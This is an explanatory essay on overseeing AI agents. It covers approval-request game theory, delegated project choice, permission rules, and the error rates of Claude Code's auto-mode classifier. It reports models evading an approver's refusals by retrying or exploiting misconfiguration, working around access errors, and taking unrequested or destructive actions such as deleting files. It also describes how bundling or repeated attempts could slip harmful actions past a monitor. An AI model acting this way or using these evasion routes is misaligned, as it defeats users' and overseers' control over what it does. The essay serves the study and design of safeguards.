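The agent's gain from the switch equals the change in the shared function. The person's gain equals that change plus the change in what the function leaves out, which is not negative under the second condition. So if the agent's gain is at least zero, the person's gain is too.

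An agent with a completion bonus fails the first condition, because it loses a reward that the principal doesn't when a bad action is stopped. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for designers of the control layer to meet. The simplest way to meet both is to give the agent and the principal the same reward, but then the theorem is almost true by definition.

They also consider players whose rewards differ slightly. Suppose each player's private reward is at most κ per step, and both players value a reward one step later at γ times its present value. If the agent gains by switching to "play", the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so a small difference in rewards could still harm her considerably over a long task.

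To test the idea, Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services and the user's request leaves something important out. In one, the user asks for guests to have access to a smart lock, and the assistant has to check who the guests are and how long their access should last. Two language models of about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and person separately. Both received the same reward, which penalised harm and charged for questions and oversight. After training, they behaved as follows, averaged over ten runs:

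| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversaw | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Models can evidently learn to ask selectively when their reward makes them weigh harm against interruption. But no people took part. A model played the person's role and oversaw nearly every risky step, whereas Anthropic's testers oversaw a far smaller share. The designers also decided in advance which steps were risky and how heavily to penalize each harm, and an agent in real use would have to judge both for itself.

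### A request as a warning

Players in the Oversight Game have no private information. Tong (2026) gives each side some in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether a bracket is giving way, which the floor operator can't see. She knows how much she cares about safety compared with speed, which the robot doesn't know. If she cares about safety, a fast grasp is worth 430 to her on average when the shelf is sound and −840 when it is not. She thinks 30% of such grasps are hazardous.

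If she infers nothing from a request, she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and allows it. Asking a question would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load usually comes down.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. An operator who cares about safety then stops the grasp whenever the robot asks. The robot should ask as long as the chance that its operator cares about safety is above 100/840, or about 12%. If that chance is 50%, this shared understanding improves the average result by 96 per grasp.

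Tong proves the result for two types of shelf and two types of operator, with independent probabilities and an operator who can only allow or stop the action. Under these conditions, the 12% threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. An operator who doesn't treat requests as evidence of a hazard would intervene only if she already thought more than 34% of grasps were hazardous. The rarer hazards are, the more her reason to intervene has to come from the request.

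Approval requests stop being informative when an agent has to make one for every action. For example, a programmer who sees a prompt before every command learns nothing about a particular command from the appearance of a prompt. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or scarce enough to be informative.

Repetition may also fix the problem. An operator who ignores requests will learn from the accidents that follow, or the robot can keep asking until she takes notice. But if she responds only from the next round on, the first hazardous grasp still goes ahead. Tong's paper is purely theoretical, and its robot cannot choose to drop the grasp itself, unlike the agent in the off-switch game. With that option, a robot that detected a failing bracket could often avoid the accident without the operator's attention.

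### What developers measure

Developers can test directly whether a model asks. OpenAI did this with its ChatGPT agent and reported that it asked in 91% of the relevant cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports how often things went wrong in tests using realistic workplace software. The tests had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions that tell the model when to pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

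| Bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate and had its largest effect on transactions. Astra's rate was already much lower, and the policy reduced it by only 0.4 points, which may be due to chance. OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard, so the rates do not predict how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

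A model can easily achieve a low rate of bad outcomes by asking about everything. Judging whether it asks when it should therefore also requires measuring how often it asks needlessly, as Overman and Bayati did at their safe steps. OpenAI's guide for developers describes Astra as more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, which matches the recommendation from the off-switch game. The guide adds that Astra may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

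The system card also reports tests of what a model does after a refusal, a question Joshi's catalogue of harnesses left open. Each run began just after a machine approver had blocked an action and told the model not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured approver, while Astra never tried to get round the refusal. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra had not trained on them, but OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

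Newer models do not always respect limits better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody had requested, although the rates remained low.

### When the instruction fails

A confirmation policy is only an instruction, like the rule against unrequested destructive commands that failed to prevent the April 2026 database deletion. Such a rule shows that the user wants a say, so an agent that shared her goals and understood what the command would do should have asked first. We can't tell which of these the agent lacked from its later explanation, because a model's account of its own behaviour may not describe what caused it.

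Sometimes the agent sees nothing to ask about. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases while running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to overwrite a variable that held a directory's location and accidentally wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. An agent that asks whenever it is in doubt would still not have asked here if it took the command for routine housekeeping.

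Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Making such an agent less certain of what the user wants would probably do little to restrain it. Better training might help, as might software that holds the action for approval whether or not the agent asks.

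## Which actions need approval, and whether a machine may give it

If software required approval for every action, users would soon stop reading the prompts, so someone has to decide which actions need it. Most permission systems for AI agents combine constrained delegation with a veto by letting some actions run immediately, forbidding others and holding the rest for approval.

The review-cost rule given earlier marks the border between allowing an action and asking about it. The border between asking and forbidding lies elsewhere, because forbidding an action also gives up the good it might have done. Asking is better than forbidding if

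share of good actions × benefit > share of bad actions × chance of missing one × harm + cost of the review

Suppose a good command is worth $10 to the user and a bad one does $5,000 of damage, as before. A careful review costs $1 and catches 90% of bad commands, while a quick glance costs 5 cents and catches 13.6%.

| Reviewer | Allow if bad commands are rarer than | Ask in between | Forbid if they are more common than |
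|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 in 4,500 | Yes | 1 in 57 |
| Glancing | 1 in 13,600 | Yes | 1 in 435 |

A user who knows she only glances at approval prompts should forbid many kinds of action that a careful reviewer could safely allow with approval.

### Refusing useful projects

Under this calculation, the approver considers each command on its own and accepts any that does more good than harm. That can be a mistake if the agent had a better option and chose not to propose it.

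*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* gives an example. The agent can always carry out project A, which is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal. Seven times in ten, it can also carry out project B, which is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. For a coding agent, A might be a workaround that hides an error and B a proper repair. The principal can see what a proposed project is worth, but not what else the agent could have proposed.

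If she accepts anything useful, the agent always proposes A and she gets 10. If she announces that she will refuse A, the agent proposes B whenever it can, and she averages 70, even though nothing happens the three times in ten that B is unavailable. Refusing A is better for her than accepting it as long as B is available more than one time in ten. Random refusal, which helped Hu and Lei's policy maker, works slightly better still. If she accepts A just under seven times in nine, the agent still proposes B whenever it can, and her average rises to about 72.

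Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study this problem in general in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, where the principal fixes a set of permitted projects and the agent picks its favourite from the permitted ones available to it. In the 2008 working version, which has the same title, they prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice, the principal should refuse some projects that would benefit her and permit none that would harm her. She loses almost nothing by refusing a project that barely benefits her, and the refusal sometimes leads the agent to choose one that is worth much more to her. She should also require a larger benefit from projects that the agent gains more from, since the agent may choose those over more of the alternatives.

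In one of their worked cases, the agent's gain u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the principal's gain v anything from −1 to 1. The number of projects varies at random around an average of μ. She does best to accept a project if

v ≥ μu / (4 + μu)

With four projects on average, a project worth 0.5 to the agent must be worth at least 1/3 to the principal to be accepted, and one worth 1 to the agent must be worth at least 1/2. The formula also gives the principal's average payoff, which can be compared with her payoff from accepting any useful project.

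| Average number of projects | Her payoff, accepting anything useful | Her payoff, best rule | Nothing goes ahead, accepting anything useful | Nothing goes ahead, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 37% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1% | 8% |

A principal who accepts anything useful never averages more than 0.5, however many projects the agent has, because the agent chooses among them without regard to her. An AI agent can often produce many solutions with little effort, which is a reason to set a high standard for it. The standard should be lower if the agent's preferences tend to match hers.

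Armstrong and Vickers consider a regulator who decides whether to approve mergers and cares equally about firms' profits and customers' gains. In the worked case, with four possible mergers on average, the regulator does best to block every merger that hurts customers, even if it is so profitable that it raises the total. This is because firms choose which merger to propose, and they pick the most profitable.

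As with random refusal, these rules work only if the principal keeps her word, even when the agent reports that it has nothing better than A. Armstrong and Vickers show that when the agent has to work to find projects, it may be best to permit some that harm the principal, so that the agent has enough reason to keep looking.

### What a fixed rule can guarantee

Finding the best rule requires detailed knowledge of what both sides gain. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a simple rule that doesn't require this knowledge. The agent examines a known number of options and proposes one, and the principal accepts any proposal worth at least a minimum amount to her. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, whatever the agent wants, the right minimum gives her on average at least half of what she would get by examining the same options herself and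 taking the best.

The principal can guarantee herself at least half the best option's average value by setting a bar that the best option clears half the time. She then gets at least the value of the bar half the time. She also gets an option's full excess over the bar whenever no other option clears it, which happens at least half the time. The best option is worth no more on average than the bar plus the average excesses of all the options, so these two gains together average at least half its value.

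The principal can often do much better by refusing poor proposals than by accepting everything. Suppose there are ten options, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and the agent ranks them in exactly the opposite order. If she accepts whatever it proposes, she gets the worst of the ten, worth 0.09 on average. If she refuses anything worth less than 0.77, she averages 0.78, compared with 0.91 if she chose for herself.

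But no acceptance rule can always guarantee the principal more than half of what she would get by choosing for herself. Suppose one option is always worth 1 to her, another is worth 100 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, and the agent always prefers the first. She gets 1 on average whether she accepts the first option or refuses it, but would average 1.99 by choosing for herself. The guarantee rises to 63% if the agent's gains are unrelated to hers. It approaches 74.5% when there are many options and she can also see what the agent gains, because she can then demand more from proposals that benefit the agent more.

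All these results assume that the principal can tell what a proposal is worth, but a user looking at a command often can't. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the agent can misstate the value of its proposal and the principal must pay to check it. If only one of a large number of options is good, searching alone costs her far too much, while an agent can direct her to it. If checking is very expensive, she may do better to pick an option unchecked than to pay to verify the agent's proposal. Neither delegating nor choosing alone guarantees any fixed share of the best achievable result, but if consulting the agent is free, a principal who picks the better of the two approaches in advance is guaranteed at least a third of it.

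### Which actions to hold

A permission rule for commands usually has to rely on features that software can recognise in advance. The most useful are the harm an action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it reaches outside the user's own environment.

Suppose a bad deletion would do $5,000 of damage, but a backup allows full recovery 99% of the time for $20. The expected damage falls to about $70, and careful review is worth its cost only if more than one such deletion in 63 is bad, compared with one in 4,500 without the backup. A good backup can therefore protect against damage better than an approval prompt. An action's reach matters because an email or a published file is hard to recall, and because the harm may fall on people who had no say in the approval.

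Claude Code's auto mode follows these criteria. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. According to Anthropic, the default blocking rules cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources and changing shared systems.

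The international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities for AI safety also concluded that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They recommended human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They would relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable, but this is safe only if those agents would behave just as well without the checks.

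Many limits that users care about are hard to write as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written as instructions for Claude Code. An automatic count suggested that the built-in permission controls could enforce only 16.6% of them, and comparison with human judgements indicated that even this figure was too high. A permission rule can match a command or a file's location, but it can't detect whether a file contains a secret.

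Software can instead choose a set of permissions for each task, but it will sometimes grant too much or too little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku, did so in 11%, but over most of the range of settings the first could complete as many tasks with less risk from unneeded permissions. When a user can grant a missing permission on request, the stricter classifier only adds an interruption, but in an overnight job a missing permission makes the task fail.

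### A plan, a batch or a single action

A user can approve a plan, a batch of actions or each action separately. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but a user who approves a plan lets the agent decide any details the plan leaves open.

If a user must accept or refuse a batch of actions as a whole, she can see each action but can't refuse a harmful one without losing the useful ones. Suppose a batch contains 19 commands worth $10 each and one that would do $150 of damage. She gains $40 by accepting the batch, although she would have refused the harmful command by itself. An agent whose objective favors the harmful command therefore has an incentive to bundle it with useful ones.

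*Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) measures how much value the principal can lose under this restriction. It extends Kleinberg and Kleinberg's problem to an agent that proposes a set of items, which the principal must accept or refuse whole. The items' values add up, and any part of a permitted set is also permitted, as with purchases under a budget. If she accepts only sets whose total value meets a fixed threshold, she is guaranteed 30% of what she could get by choosing for herself. A more elaborate rule guarantees just over 41%, and no rule can guarantee more than about 48%. When the agent proposes a single item, she can be guaranteed half. Part of the difficulty with sets is that the rule can depend only on what the agent included, so she cannot refuse a set for leaving out something valuable that she never saw.

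Approving each action separately avoids bundling but requires more prompts. The designer also has to decide what counts as one action. Auto mode judges a chain of commands as a single action, so an agent cannot make a harmful step look minor by attaching it to harmless ones.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a workable rule for how far an approval extends, in its instructions for judging an agent's conduct. "Go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that moment on. A question from the user, silence, or an earlier yes to different work does not count as approval.

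Even with rules like this, people often find it hard to say what a user authorised. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 changes in simulated office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 changes got no clear majority either way. A prompt that names the exact action and its target removes much of this doubt. The software must then run that action and no other. *Approval Laundering* (2026) documents that the action carried out may differ from the one approved, even when the approval was correct.

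### How auto mode decides

The approver in auto mode is a Claude model used as a classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands and other tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its actions, and removes the contents of files and web pages so that instructions planted there cannot reach the approver. When Anthropic put this material back in a test, the classifier did worse. But without this material, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel, or made it up. Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts about its surroundings, including whether a code repository is public.

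The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks what the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of real actions that had gone too far and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is bad, then for every 10,000 actions the slower stage lets through about one more bad action and prevents about 810 false alarms. If a bad action costs $5,000, adding the slower stage is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs more than about $6.40. If one action in 10,000 is bad, that threshold falls to 64 cents. The best setting therefore depends on how often the agent errs and how much a false alarm costs. An agent usually recovers from a false alarm by trying another route.

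Some actions cannot be approved in auto mode. The classifier is designed to refuse to send code or secrets outside, even at the user's request, and administrators can add further prohibitions. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run it herself. Auto mode also suspends any of her own rules that are broad enough to allow almost any program. A project's settings file cannot remove the checks either. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a session with project settings that would remove them starts in Manual mode instead.

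When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying until the approver mistakenly let an action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would do so 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a refusal should also affect how later actions are handled.

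### How often it errs

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear, but not how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. The table compares the result with Anthropic's published figures, including those from a retest by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

| Date and source | What was tested | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
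|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026, Anthropic | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| By April 2026, Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| April 2026, Ji and colleagues | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 32% of those the classifier saw |
| August 2026, Anthropic | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
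| August 2026, Apollo retest | Artificial attacks | 12% before changes, 7% after | Not reported |

These rates do not form a trend, because each test used different actions. The 17% comes from the test closest to ordinary work, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

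Ji and colleagues' 81% covers the whole permission system, which sent only 160 of the 253 actions to the classifier. Among those 160, the classifier missed 70% of the actions it should have stopped. It blocked the other 30% or so, but also 32% of the harmless actions, so its verdict on these tasks was no better than chance. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous tasks on purpose and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The right answer to some of these tasks may also be debatable, because people often disagree about what a user authorised. Even so, the classifier was little help on tasks where permission was in doubt, which is where an approver is most useful.

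Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate in Apollo's retest fell from 12% to 7%. The retest combined those attacks with others that Anthropic had never seen, so the fall may overstate the gain. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8%.

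Machine approvers vary widely in how well they distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same operation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested three of them on 24 pairs of related cases. A small model judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, a larger model from the same family in 23, and a third model in 20. A machine approver needs to be tested with the specific model and rules it will use, and retested whenever either changes.

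### Dessein's intermediary

In his study of delegation, Dessein found cases in which a principal should give the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between hers and the agent's. The agent tells the intermediary more than it would tell the principal because it disagrees less with the intermediary, and the intermediary chooses something closer to what the principal wants than the agent would.

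In the standard model, when the agent has a bias of 0.25, the principal loses 0.0625 on average under full delegation and 0.0833 under advice. If an intermediary with a bias of 0.125 takes the agent's advice and decides, the agent can reveal whether θ is in the lowest quarter of its range or above it. The principal then loses 0.0521 on average, 0.0156 from the intermediary's bias and 0.0365 from what the agent leaves out. If the agent's bias is only 0.1, however, every such intermediary does worse than full delegation, because the agent's choices are already close to what the principal wants.

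Like Dessein's intermediary, a machine approver stands between the user and the agent, and its developer can set how cautious it is. But Dessein's intermediary learns from what the agent tells it and can choose any action, whereas auto mode's classifier is designed to ignore the agent's explanations and can only allow or block. The classifier helps instead because, unlike the user, it examines the fiftieth command as closely as the first.

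The analogy also leaves out mistakes. Dessein's intermediary wants different things from the principal but draws the correct conclusion from what it hears. A machine approver can misunderstand an action, and it may do so in the same cases as the agent. In Claude Code, the agent and the approver are both Claude models. If the agent proposes a harmful command because it mistakes it for routine housekeeping, an approver with similar training may make the same mistake.

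Suppose the approver catches 89% of the agent's errors that it would not make itself, but only 10% of those it would. If the agent's errors are split evenly between the two kinds, the approver catches about half of them. A test with planted commands would not reveal this problem, because the agent did not choose those commands. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents the approver from adopting its reasoning, but not from reaching the same wrong conclusion on its own.

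Using a different model as the approver might help. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, which shows that the proposer and approver can come from different developers. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since models from different companies may have learned similar mistakes from similar data. The paper also introduces a test environment that rolls back blocked commands, which limits the damage when a reviewer has to see an action's effects to judge it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
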